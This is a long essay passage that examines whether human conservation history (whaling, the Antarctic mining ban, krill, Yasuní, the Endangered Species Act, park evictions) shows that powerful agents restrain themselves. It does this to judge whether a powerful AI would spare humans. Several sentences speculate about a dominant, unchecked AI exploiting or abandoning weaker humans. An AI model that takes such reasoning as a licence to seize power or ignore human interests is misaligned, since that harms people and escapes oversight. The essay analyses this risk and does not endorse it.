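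The result depends on the price of whales. If the price rose by about 5% a year as whales became scarce, the living stock would gain value as fast as money in the bank, and the company could wait without losing money. The price of whale oil was unlikely to keep rising that fast, because makers of soap and margarine could switch to other fats. Selling everything at once might also flood the market, as whalers did in 1930–31. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979), Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser allowed for profits that don't rise in proportion to the catch. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, extinction is the best policy only if the initial stock is small.

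Hunting costs matter too, because whalers stop when the remaining whales aren't worth catching. Suppose that once only 500 are left, finding one costs more than it sells for, so the hunt stops. The species survives if it can recover from 200, but if it needs at least 800, it dies out even though nobody hunts the last 500. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argues that extinction depends entirely on how the number left when hunting stops compares with the number needed for recovery. Hunting several species at once raises the risk, because a ship already at sea for fin whales can shoot a rare blue whale at little extra cost.

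Whales are also cheaper to find when they are plentiful, which gives the company a reason to keep more of them. An interest rate just above the growth rate may therefore not be enough to make extinction profitable. In Clark's model, extinction is always profitable if the interest rate is more than twice the growth rate and the last whale is still worth catching. The 8% interest rate is more than twice the 3% growth rate. Other economists made different assumptions and got different answers. Sinn (1982) changed one assumption about harvesting in a similar model and found that even a very slow-growing species should survive.

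So extinction is sometimes the most profitable policy. The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who covered the commission's meetings, thought the theory fitted the history well. In a passage he reproduces in *The price of whales*, he calls the disasters of whaling "entirely rational responses to the motive of maximising profits".

The whales in Clark's model remain useful throughout, yet their owner may still profit most by killing them all. This weakens the hope that a powerful AI would look after people because it needed them.

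### The 1982 moratorium

The International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling in July 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to testimony to the U.S. Congress (1982). The moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes cast and got 78%, so two more votes against would have defeated it. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season in the open ocean and the 1986 season on the coasts. It also provided for a review by 1990 at the latest, after which the commission might set new limits.

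Governments had several ways to avoid the ban. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains that a member of the commission that objects to a decision within 90 days is exempt from it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but the ban still doesn't bind Norway or Russia, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. The 1946 convention also lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. Japan killed more than 15,000 whales in the three decades after 1985, mostly under such permits.

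The exception for Indigenous hunters is easier to defend. It covers communities that hunt for their own needs, in places such as Alaska and Greenland, and requires catches low enough for depleted stocks to recover. These hunters killed 369 whales in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling*.

The vote changed less than its wording suggests, because the commission had already stopped most hunting of the biggest species. For the 1982–83 season in the Southern Hemisphere, it had set limits of zero for fin, sei and sperm whales and 7,072 for minke whales, so the new ban there mostly protected minkes. Minkes are small, and whalers had largely ignored them until the larger whales ran out.

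### Whaling and whales since the ban

Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the campaign group EIA (2024). By comparison, whalers killed about 46,000 in the Antarctic in the 1937–38 season alone.

Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and has killed more than 17,000 minke whales since the moratorium took effect. EIA reports that it killed about 2,000 a year before the moratorium. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Iceland left in 1992, rejoined with a reservation that exempts it from the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

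*The return of whale hunting in Iceland stirs public debate* (Hivert, 2026) reports that Iceland's only active whaling company, Hvalur, didn't use its quotas in 2024 or 2025 because it couldn't find a market. Its ships went out again in 2026 and killed 93 fin whales in 94 days, about 25 of which they spent in the fjord because of bad weather (*Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales*, Iceland Review, 2026).

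Several whale species have recovered a good deal. The sei whale moved from Endangered to Vulnerable in December 2026. Nitnaware gives IUCN's estimate that there were around 15,000 mature sei whales in the mid-1970s and around 45,000 today, though the population may still be 50–70% below its 1956 level. Tripling in 50 years is growth of about 2.2% a year. In Clark's model, whalers earn more by killing whales that multiply this slowly and banking the proceeds than by leaving them to breed. Most hunting of sei whales ended in the 1970s, so the moratorium didn't start their recovery, but it has kept most whalers from hunting them again.

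Fin whales are still Vulnerable worldwide but of Least Concern in the North Atlantic. Sperm whales were still Vulnerable when IUCN reassessed them in 2025. IUCN NL, the organisation's Dutch branch, attributes most of the Antarctic fur seal's decline to climate change, but lists competition for krill from returning whales as another possible threat.

### Had the whalers run out of whales?

Countries stopped whaling when they did in large part because whales had become scarce. Whaling was already declining by the 1970s because there were too few whales, and some national fleets had stopped before the vote on the moratorium, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). The Soviet Union broke up or converted four of its last five whaling fleets between 1975 and 1979. Many of the governments that voted for the ban had no whalers left to oppose it, much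 as Congress found it easier to protect bison once the hide trade was over.

But scarcity alone doesn't explain the total ban, because the existing limits were already zero for the scarce species and generous for the plentiful one. It also can't explain why people still oppose hunting fin whales in the North Atlantic, where IUCN considers the population healthy enough for a managed hunt.

### Did people stop needing whale oil?

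Cheaper fats help to explain why whaling became a poor business in Europe and why nobody rushed back into it when whale numbers rose. By the second half of the century, meat had become the main product, and most countries had little demand for it. Foyn had tried to sell whale meat to Norwegians, but they found it unpalatable until marketing campaigns changed their minds decades later.

Japan had a long tradition of eating whale, so vegetable oil gave it no reason to stop whaling. Substitutes had also failed to protect whales before. Kerosene replaced whale oil in most lamps during the 19th century, but in the 20th century whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales for soap, margarine and meat. Similarly, Hvalur's two-year pause protected the fin whales around Iceland only until the company started hunting again.

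### Or did they come to think it was wrong?

Many people came to see whaling as wrong, part of a wider growth in concern for animals. Sports Illustrated wrote in 1970 that destroying the blue whale in the decade of the moon landing would be "a crime beyond belief". Greenpeace activists followed whaling ships and tried to get in their way. Ten years after the vote, the British fisheries minister John Gummer said that the world would not risk a return to "the barbarity of the past" and that anyone who wanted to lift the ban had to prove their case (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

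Moral feeling best explains why the ban covered minkes and why it has lasted. The ban stayed in place after the 1990 deadline for the review passed. By 1993 a Japanese delegate complained that the commission had forgotten its original goal of managing whaling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds*. His complaint had some basis, since the convention was supposed to keep whaling going.

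However, moral feeling doesn't explain why the big European fleets left the Antarctic. Japan bought British, Norwegian and Dutch whaling fleets until the late 1960s, and after 1962 it bought them mainly for their quotas. A company that had quit whaling to protect whales would be very unlikely to have sold its ship and quota to another whaler.

Moral feeling also didn't persuade the governments that still wanted to hunt. Norway announced in 1986 that it would stop, at least temporarily, after the United States moved to boycott Norwegian fish, according to UPI's *Norway to Eliminate Whaling*. The Americans behind the boycott may well have cared about whales, but a government that stops whaling to sell fish is acting in its own interest, so its decision doesn't pass the test for restraint.

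Some of the continuing opposition has other motives too. After the Soviet deception, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone could police a limited hunt, and whale-watching companies need live whales. Holt mentions both, along with a growing belief that whaling is inhumane and should end because it no longer meets any human need. It is much easier to condemn whaling in a country where nobody needs whales, as is the case in most of the commission's member countries. The commission started with 14 whaling nations and now has 88 members, nearly all of which give up little or nothing by keeping the ban.

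Whale depletion and cheap substitutes for whale products had left few people with a reason to fight a ban. Moral concern then extended the ban to whales that were still worth hunting. That extension was real restraint by some, but three of the countries that had the most to lose from it still hunt whales.

Iceland may soon be a better test of restraint. *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026) reports that the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently. In a recent poll, 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. Hvalur, the country's last whaling company, employs about 150 people in the season and had a quota of 150 fin whales in 2026, from a stock that is in no danger. If parliament passes the bill, Iceland will give up a hunt it could have continued, which most of the countries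 that voted for the moratorium in 1982 did not do. Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, expects the bill to fail like the earlier ones.

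## Why has nobody mined Antarctica?

No country had a mine in Antarctica when governments banned mining there in 1991. But the ban covers the whole continent, and the treaty lists Antarctica's "intrinsic value" among the reasons for protecting it, which sounds like valuing the continent for its own sake. Whether the ban counts as restraint depends mostly on whether the minerals were worth anything to those governments.

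### The treaty that would have allowed mining

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most other countries recognise none of these claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left the dispute unresolved and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, but it had no rules on mining. The treaty's voting members spent six years in the 1980s negotiating such rules, and in June 1988 they adopted a minerals convention, on the assumption that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. Jackson (2019), in *Who saved Antarctica?*, notes that nobody knew of any Antarctic minerals worth mining at the time. The negotiators wanted rules in place in case somebody found some.

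The convention could take effect only if all seven claimants joined, so any one of them could block it. France was the first to express doubts, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship sank off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Australian environmentalists were already pressing their government not to sign, and after the Alaskan spill the leader of the opposition joined them.

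On 22 May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government would not sign the Antarctic mining convention. Hawke (1989), in *Transcript of Joint News Conference with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC*, admitted that the convention might be better than nothing. His ministers had considered signing it and then vetoing every mine, but their lawyers advised that international law would not allow a country to join a mining treaty while declaring that it would block all mining. When a journalist pointed out that Australia might end up with neither a convention nor a ban, Hawke replied that every strategy has risks.

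France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the campaign in August. The following February, Hawke welcomed New Zealand's decision to set the convention aside (Hawke 1990). The United States and the United Kingdom opposed a ban but eventually gave way, and in October 1991 the consultative parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol. It took effect on 14 January 1998.

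The motives were mixed. Hawke spoke of a duty to protect a fragile environment, but the Australian Treasury had objected to the minerals convention only over revenue and subsidies. Some accused Hawke of chasing votes. In a later speech, reproduced by PM Transcripts, he called this a "fantasy" and denied that Australia would change its mind when convenient. A politician's denial is weak evidence, but Australia has supported the ban ever since.

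### The ban does not expire in 2048

Article 7 of the protocol reads in full, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban has no end date, but many people believe it runs out in 2048. The treaty's members committed themselves to "dispelling the myth" in a 2023 resolution, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023). Others make a second mistake and give the year as 2041, counting 50 years from the protocol's adoption instead of from the day it took effect.

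What changes in 2048 is the procedure for amending the protocol. Until then, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every consultative party, as Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains. Afterwards there is a second route under Article 25, whose text appears in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991):

1. Any consultative party can demand a conference to review the protocol.
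2. The conference can change the ban by a majority of the protocol's members, which must include three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991. There were 26 of those, so at least 20 have to agree. The change must come with binding rules for deciding which mining is acceptable, and those rules must safeguard the interests of countries on both sides of the dispute over territory.
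3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties have to ratify the change. There are now 29, so that means 22, but they must include all 26 from 1991.

Any one of those 26 countries can therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify.

Members have one way to escape the ban. If a change adopted by a conference has not taken effect within three years, any member may announce that it is leaving the protocol, and the ban stops applying to it two years later. The earliest this could happen is 2053. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that the United States had wanted a ban that could end. But no country can leave this way until at least 20 of the 26 have voted for a change, so any seven of them can prevent this by voting no.

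### What are governments giving up?

*Potential Mineral Resources in Antarctica*, a 1989 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported small amounts of several minerals but no deposits of commercial interest. Such deposits probably exist under the ice, since the neighbouring continents that were once joined to Antarctica have them. But a metal deposit would have needed ore worth $200 to $400 a ton in the ground to be worth mining. An oil field would have needed several billion barrels, and even then the world oil price would have had to at least double.

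OTA's *Polar Prospects* expected no mine or oil field for about three decades, "if ever". That forecast did not assume a ban, and OTA recommended ratifying the minerals convention. The Madrid Protocol therefore probably prevented no mining or drilling in roughly its first twenty years, because neither would have been profitable.

Governments did give up the chance of a valuable discovery later, but a small chance of profit decades away is worth little today. Suppose there was a 5% chance that Antarctica would yield $100 billion in profit 50 years after the ban. The expected profit would be $5 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, money grows about 11.5-fold in 50 years, so that $5 billion was worth about $436 million when governments signed. Divided equally among 26 countries, it comes to about $17 million each, less than the price of a fighter jet. These numbers are invented, and a government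 that expected an oil shortage would have put the value much higher.

The ban also let governments avoid settling who owns Antarctica's minerals. A mining company needs to know who can license the mine and collect the royalties, and countries don't agree on that in Antarctica. The minerals convention tried to work around the problem, and Hawke's Treasury was one of several parties unhappy with the result. The protocol's preamble includes the aim of keeping Antarctica from becoming an object of "international discord". That is a good reason for a ban, but it reflects prudence rather than concern for other species.

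People may give up more by not mining Antarctica as its ice melts. Lucas, Hoggard and colleagues (2026) project that melting could expose up to about 120,000 square kilometres of new land over the next three centuries. That would bring the ice-free area to more than six times its current size, though still only about 1% of the continent. The largest share of the new land would be in areas claimed by Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom, which have deposits of copper, gold, silver and iron, according to Eos' *As Ice Recedes and Land Rebounds, Antarctica's Mineral Resources Come into Focus*.

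### Russia's surveys

Russia has been looking for oil and gas in the Southern Ocean since the ban took effect, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023). Russia's survey ship sails from Cape Town. Russia calls the work scientific research, which Article 7 allows.

In a seismic survey, geologists send sound waves into the seabed and reconstruct the layers of rock from the echoes. They use these surveys for pure science, but the same data can help show how a continent formed or where to drill. Whether a country publishes the results is a better guide to its purpose than the survey itself, because the Antarctic Treaty requires countries to share scientific observations freely. Russia hasn't broken the ban by drilling, but a government that intended never to mine would have little reason to look for oil. This suggests that Russia, at least, wants to keep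 the minerals available.

No government seems to be openly trying to lift the mining ban. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) on the May 2026 treaty meeting in Hiroshima covers tourism, climate change and penguins but does not mention mining. At the same meeting, China and Russia blocked a proposal to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, although an overwhelming majority supported it (Jiji Press, *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*).

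Because decisions need unanimity, any one country can block a repeal of the mining ban or new protection for penguins. The rule preserves whatever is already in place, so a weaker party that wants a promise from a stronger one should try to get it early, before the stronger party has a use for the resource. But the Antarctic promise also depends on 26 governments that can hold each other to it. A single AI with no rivals could make the same promise, but nobody could enforce it.

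### Krill

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. They are much easier to reach than Antarctic ore, and fleets already catch them for fish feed and dietary supplements. The commission that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean caps the catch in the main fishing region at 620,000 tonnes a year. A 2019 survey estimated that the region had about 63 million tonnes of krill, so the fleets have to leave around 99% of it.

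In 2025 the fleets reached the cap for the first time, and the fishery closed with about four months of the season left, so ships that could have kept making money had to stop. The motive partly passes the test. The commission's founding convention requires it to leave enough krill for the animals that eat it and to let depleted populations recover, but the cap also protects future catches, as throwing back the young trout does.

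A separate rule used to spread the catch over several areas, so that ships would not take too much near any one group of penguin colonies. It expired after China and Russia blocked its renewal. At the 2025 treaty meeting, several countries complained that this had led to the region's highest krill catch in decades (Daily Maverick, 2026). The commission met again in Hobart, Australia, in October 2026. Delegates left without revised fishing rules, and pressure to expand the harvest was growing, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). They also failed, for the tenth year in a row, to agree on new marine reserves.

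The same two governments let the krill rule lapse by withholding the consent it needed to continue. They are still bound by the mining ban because they would need everyone's consent to end it.

### The deep seabed

Potato-sized rocks called nodules, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, are scattered across parts of the deep ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN's law of the sea, controls mining outside national waters. By late 2025 about 40 countries had called for a pause or a ban, mainly because biologists know so little about what lives on the deep seabed.

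Many of these countries give up nothing by taking this position, since they have no mining industry that could reach the nodules. France and Germany may be giving up more, because both sponsor exploration of the seabed and could expect to profit from it. But a pause until scientists know more would still allow mining later, and nobody has yet shown that deep-sea mining is profitable, so the position so far reflects caution more than sacrifice.

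The United States never joined the authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in international waters, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for one within days. The authority still has no mining rules of its own. Its council met in July 2026 but didn't agree on a framework, PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) reports. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that it also extended a disputed exploration contract. Only some of the delay could be restraint, since it comes partly from countries that want to protect the seabed and partly from countries that want to mine but can't agree on terms.

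### The central Arctic Ocean

In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to start commercial fishing in the international waters around the North Pole, an area of about 2.8 million square kilometres. The countries include Russia, China and the United States. The agreement took effect in 2021 and lasts until 2037, then renews every five years unless a member objects.

Nobody had ever fished there commercially. Ice covered the area all year until recently, and there are no known stocks worth fishing. The agreement also provides for research into whether fishing could be sustainable, so its members may well fish there one day. They had seen fleets rush into an unregulated patch of the Bering Sea in the 1980s and the pollock there collapse within a few years. The governments acted sensibly and, unusually, before the damage was done, but they gave up almost nothing.

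### Yasuní

Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, is one of the most species-rich places on Earth. It also has a large amount of oil and is home to Indigenous groups who avoid contact with outsiders. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil under one part of the park in the ground if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn. By 2013 they had paid about $13 million, or 0.4% of what he had asked for. Correa gave up, and the state oil company began pumping in 2016.

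In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop drilling, with about 59% in favor of leaving the oil in the ground. The oil field was then producing about 55,000 barrels a day. The oil company estimated that closing it would cost the country $13.8 billion over twenty years, or $690 million a year, roughly 0.6% of Ecuador's output. The company had a reason to exaggerate the loss, but even half that share would be several times the share of world output that governments spend on protecting biodiversity and landscapes, and Ecuador is not a rich country.

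Many voters were thinking of the people in the forest as well as the animals, and others were thinking of the climate. Ecuador was able to extract the oil and was profiting from it, but most voters wanted to give it up for reasons other than their own later gain, which few of them could have expected.

The remaining condition is that the oil stays in the ground. Ecuador's Constitutional Court had given the government a year to shut the field. The government closed the first wells in August 2024 and said the rest would take at least five more years. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to carry out the voters' decision, but two years after the vote nearly all of the field's more than 200 wells were still open.

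### Comparing the cases

| Resource | Cost of leaving it | How easy it is to reach | Main motives | How durable the protection is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minerals | Very low so far | Very hard | Wilderness, science, avoiding a fight over territory | High: any of 26 countries can block repeal |
| Antarctic krill above the cap | Moderate for the fleets | Easy | Food for whales and penguins, future catches | Mixed: the cap held in 2025, but the rule on spreading the catch lapsed |
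| Deep-sea minerals | Unknown | Hard, but getting easier | Caution, concern for deep-sea life | Low: the United States is pursuing its own permits |
| Central Arctic fish | Close to zero | Hard, but getting easier as ice melts | Future catches | Moderate: one member can end it from 2037 |
| Yasuní oil | High for Ecuador | Already in production | Isolated peoples, wildlife, climate | Low: the government has been slow to obey the vote |

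The vote in Ecuador is the strongest evidence that people will knowingly give up a lot of money for reasons other than their own gain. The krill cap is decent evidence on a smaller scale, since it made working ships stop. The Antarctic ban is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests, though it would become strong if somebody found a rich deposit and the 26 governments still kept the ban. The promises that gave up the least money have also been the easiest to keep. Antarctica's minerals are still in the ground, but oil was still flowing out of Yasuní two years after Ecuadorians voted to stop it.

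## Does humanity restrain itself, or do some people restrain others?

Ecuador's government kept pumping oil from under Yasuní after voters decided to leave it in the ground. Whether Ecuador showed restraint depends on which Ecuadorians one means. The argument from restraint has the same problem, because it treats humanity as a single agent that could take everything and chooses not to. In many of the cases so far, some people stopped other people. For example, sport hunters helped put market hunters out of business, and countries without whalers outvoted countries that had them.

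On this view, conservation results from a struggle among humans, and animals survive where their defenders win. If so, the record is decent evidence about how powerful agents check one another, but poor evidence about what a single powerful agent does when nobody can stop it. The United States Endangered Species Act of 1973 is a good test of this view because fifty years of lawsuits document in detail who wanted what.

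### What the Act requires

The Act restrains people mainly through two sections. Section 7 requires federal agencies to make sure that nothing they do, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy habitat the government has designated as critical (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*). Section 9 also applies to companies and private landowners. It forbids them to "take" a listed animal, which includes killing, trapping, harassing and harming it. Anyone can petition the government to list a species, and anyone can sue to enforce the Act.

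Congress passed the Act by 92 votes to 0 in the Senate and 355 to 4 in the House. A 1966 law had required agencies to preserve the habitats of threatened species only as far as was "practicable" and consistent with the agencies' main purposes. The 1973 Act dropped that qualification.

The motives were partly selfish. A House committee argued that rare plants might contain cures for cancer and that "sheer self-interest impels us to be cautious". But if legislators had cared only about useful species, they would presumably have kept the loophole for the others.

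### The snail darter

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would flood 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland. The project would bring the region shoreline development, flood control and enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. Local people and conservation groups were already fighting the dam in court when a zoologist, David Etnier, found an unknown fish in the river in 1973. The snail darter is about three inches long, and it seemed to live only in the stretch that the reservoir would cover. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act about four months later. The dam's opponents got the fish listed in 1975 and sued.

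The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably doom the fish but refused to stop it. The project was about 80% complete, and abandoning it would waste some $53 million of the $78 million already spent. An appeals court reversed the decision, and in June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill*. By then the dam had cost over $100 million and needed only its gates closed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". He reasoned that Congress had treated the value of a species as incalculable, so judges had no authority to weigh the loss of the fish against the loss of the dam.

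The federal government was on both sides of this case, although the outcome alone would make it one of the clearest examples of restraint on record. The Department of the Interior had listed the fish, while the Attorney General argued TVA's case in person. Congress had passed the Act but also funded the dam every year, and its spending committees urged TVA to finish it. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and an association of valley landowners both filed briefs against the dam. The valley contained the sites of old Cherokee towns, and some of these opponents probably cared more about the land than about the darter.

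Within months, Congress amended the Act to create the Endangered Species Committee, made up of six senior federal officials and one person from the affected state. It is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can let an agency go ahead with a project that may wipe out a species. An exemption normally needs five of the seven votes. The members must find that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would conserve the species, and that the project matters to a whole region or the nation.

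Tellico was one of the committee's first cases, and in January 1979 the members unanimously refused to exempt it. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that although the dam was 95% complete, its benefits would not cover the cost of finishing it. The refusal helped the fish, but it is weak evidence of restraint, which requires giving up a gain.

Tennessee's politicians then bypassed the committee. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* describes how Senator Howard Baker and others secured a law exempting the dam. They attached the exemption to a spending bill, which President Carter signed in September 1979, and TVA closed the dam's gates that November. The Supreme Court's protection for the fish had lasted 15 months. The government's own economists thought the dam was a bad investment, but a bad investment for the country can still benefit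 the politicians whose district gets the money.

The snail darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some fish to other rivers, and people later found more populations elsewhere. The government declared the species recovered in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near and colleagues argued from its genes and anatomy that it had never been a separate species, only an eastern population of a known fish. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued the darter's case in 1978, disputed this. Even if Near is right, the case is no worse as evidence about motives, because everyone involved in the 1970s thought they were deciding the fate of a species.

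### Has the Act worked?

About 1,700 species have been listed under the US Endangered Species Act since 1973, and only 32 of them, about 2%, have gone extinct, according to Bittel (2026) in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, published by the campaign group NRDC. Critics prefer to count recoveries. The Property and Environment Research Center, which favours market approaches to conservation, estimated in 2023 that about 3% of listed species had recovered. Recovery is a reasonable measure, because the Act defines conservation as bringing a species to the point where it no longer needs the Act.

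Both figures can be right, since roughly 95% of listed species have neither died out nor recovered. The dispute is about how to score those species, and neither count shows what would have happened without the Act. Some of the 32 had probably died out before the government listed them, and some of the survivors would have lived without help. Noah Greenwald and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions, but they had to assume how fast species in such danger die out without protection. If the true rate were half as high, the number saved would be about half as large. The researchers also work for a group that often sues to enforce the Act.

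The recovery rate is low partly because species are listed late. In 2022 Erich Eberhard, David Wilcove and Andrew Dobson found that most species had very small populations by the time they got protection, and that funding per species had fallen since the 1980s. A plant with a few hundred individuals left may need many decades to recover, even with good care.

As evidence about how a powerful AI might treat people, a low extinction rate suggests that the weaker party would survive. But a low recovery rate suggests that it might depend indefinitely on the stronger party's goodwill, and Americans' goodwill toward other species has been unsteady lately.

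### Habitat and "harm"

For decades, federal rules defined "harm" to include destroying habitat in a way that kills or injures protected animals. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995. In April 2025, the Trump administration proposed dropping it, and in July 2026 it made the change final. The change took effect on 14 September (Jones, 2026, *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection*).

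Suppose that while a pair of listed owls is away, a landowner fells the only trees where they can nest. The owls return, find no shelter and die. Under the old definition, a prosecutor could treat the felling as harm. Now habitat destruction doesn't automatically count, and the prosecutor would have to show that the landowner directly injured or killed the owls.

Section 7 still forbids federal agencies from destroying critical habitat, so the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026) goes too far in describing the change as removing "nearly all habitat protections". The change probably matters most on private land, because Section 7 doesn't cover landowners who need no federal permit or money. The Sierra Club and other groups have sued to restore the old definition, according to Law360's *ESA 'Harm' Rollback Defies 50-Year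 Precedent, Groups Say*.

### Fifty-one whales

The God Squad granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years, in 1979 and 1992. The 1992 exemption allowed logging in northern spotted owl habitat in Oregon, and the government withdrew it after a lawsuit.

On 31 March 2026 the committee met again and exempted all oil and gas activity under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the country was at war with Iran. Under the Act, the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires it. Nobody had used that clause before. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes and the vote was unanimous, according to The Lens' *Trump's 'God Squad' blocks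 endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*.

Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf, has the most to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) gives 51 as the latest official estimate of its population. In 2025 the government's fisheries scientists found that oil and gas work could threaten the whale's survival without precautions, such as measures to stop ships from hitting it.

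Companies had been producing oil under those precautions, so protecting the whale did not require anyone to stop drilling. Hegseth was concerned that a court might later order a halt. In Earthjustice's *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*, the conservation groups object that he offered no evidence of an irreconcilable conflict between the Act and drilling. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), writing for the industry's benefit in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, note that some operators found the whale rules onerous, so the restraint burdened them somewhat, though apparently not very much.

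It is unclear how much protection the whales have lost. The exemption order requires companies to continue the safeguards in the existing wildlife assessments, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026), but Noe and colleagues expected the earlier measures to become unenforceable. The whales are still covered by a separate law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no exemption committee like the God Squad.

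No court has yet decided whether the exemption is legal. In April a Louisiana judge withdrew an order that would have made the government redo its study of drilling and the whale (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026)). In June a Maryland judge dismissed a challenge to the same study because the exemption had made the challenge moot. In November district judges dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself. In the last, on 23 November, the judge held that Congress had assigned such disputes to the appeals courts. Cases are pending in one of those courts, the Fifth Circuit.

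Private groups can sometimes take over when the government stops defending a species. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit let two such groups join a lawsuit over the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse of the southern plains, after officials signalled that they would no longer argue for its listing (Law360's *5th Circ. Says Enviro Groups Timely In Prairie-Chicken Fight*). But the government settled with Texas over the dunes sagebrush lizard and agreed to scrap its listing, despite protests from the group that had requested it (Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing*).

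### People who lost their land to parks

In these American cases, both sides had lawyers. Elsewhere, the burden of conservation has often fallen on people who had no say in it. In 1991 Uganda turned the Bwindi and Mgahinga forests into national parks, largely to protect mountain gorillas, and evicted the Batwa, who had lived there by hunting and gathering. Most got no land in return. Mountain gorillas now number more than 1,000, and in 2018 the IUCN moved them from critically endangered to endangered.

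Musk has animals like these in mind when he says that people choose to spare the apes. But the Batwa gave up the forest against their will. The officials and foreign donors who wanted the parks gave up much less, and Uganda earns money from tourists who come to see the gorillas. Forcing somebody else to leave a resource alone doesn't count as restraint, even if the effect on the gorillas is the same.

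Nobody knows how many people conservation has displaced. The journalist Mark Dowie reported in 2005 that estimates ranged from five million to tens of millions worldwide. The range is wide partly because researchers have had to multiply the area of reserves by a guess at how many people used to live on each square kilometre. For a million square kilometres of reserves, raising the guess from one person per square kilometre to 15 raises the estimate from one million people to 15 million. Some researchers also count people who stayed in their homes but lost the right to graze cattle or collect firewood.

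In 2006, Dan Brockington and James Igoe compiled nearly 250 reports of evictions from parks, though they thought the reports were poor in quality. Most of the reports came out after 1990, but most of the parks they covered dated from before 1980, so many evictions had probably gone unstudied for decades. The lack of a report on a park therefore doesn't show that it displaced nobody. The total is certainly large, but there isn't enough evidence to give a precise figure.

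### Parks that shrink

Governments can also take protection away. In 1905 Congress cut a large piece out of Yosemite National Park, where miners and loggers wanted land, and in 1913 it let San Francisco dam a valley inside the park.

Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) found 3,749 cases worldwide between 1892 and 2018 in which governments had shrunk a protected area, abolished it or loosened its rules. These decisions removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. About 62% of the cases were connected with industrial projects such as mines, oil fields and dams.

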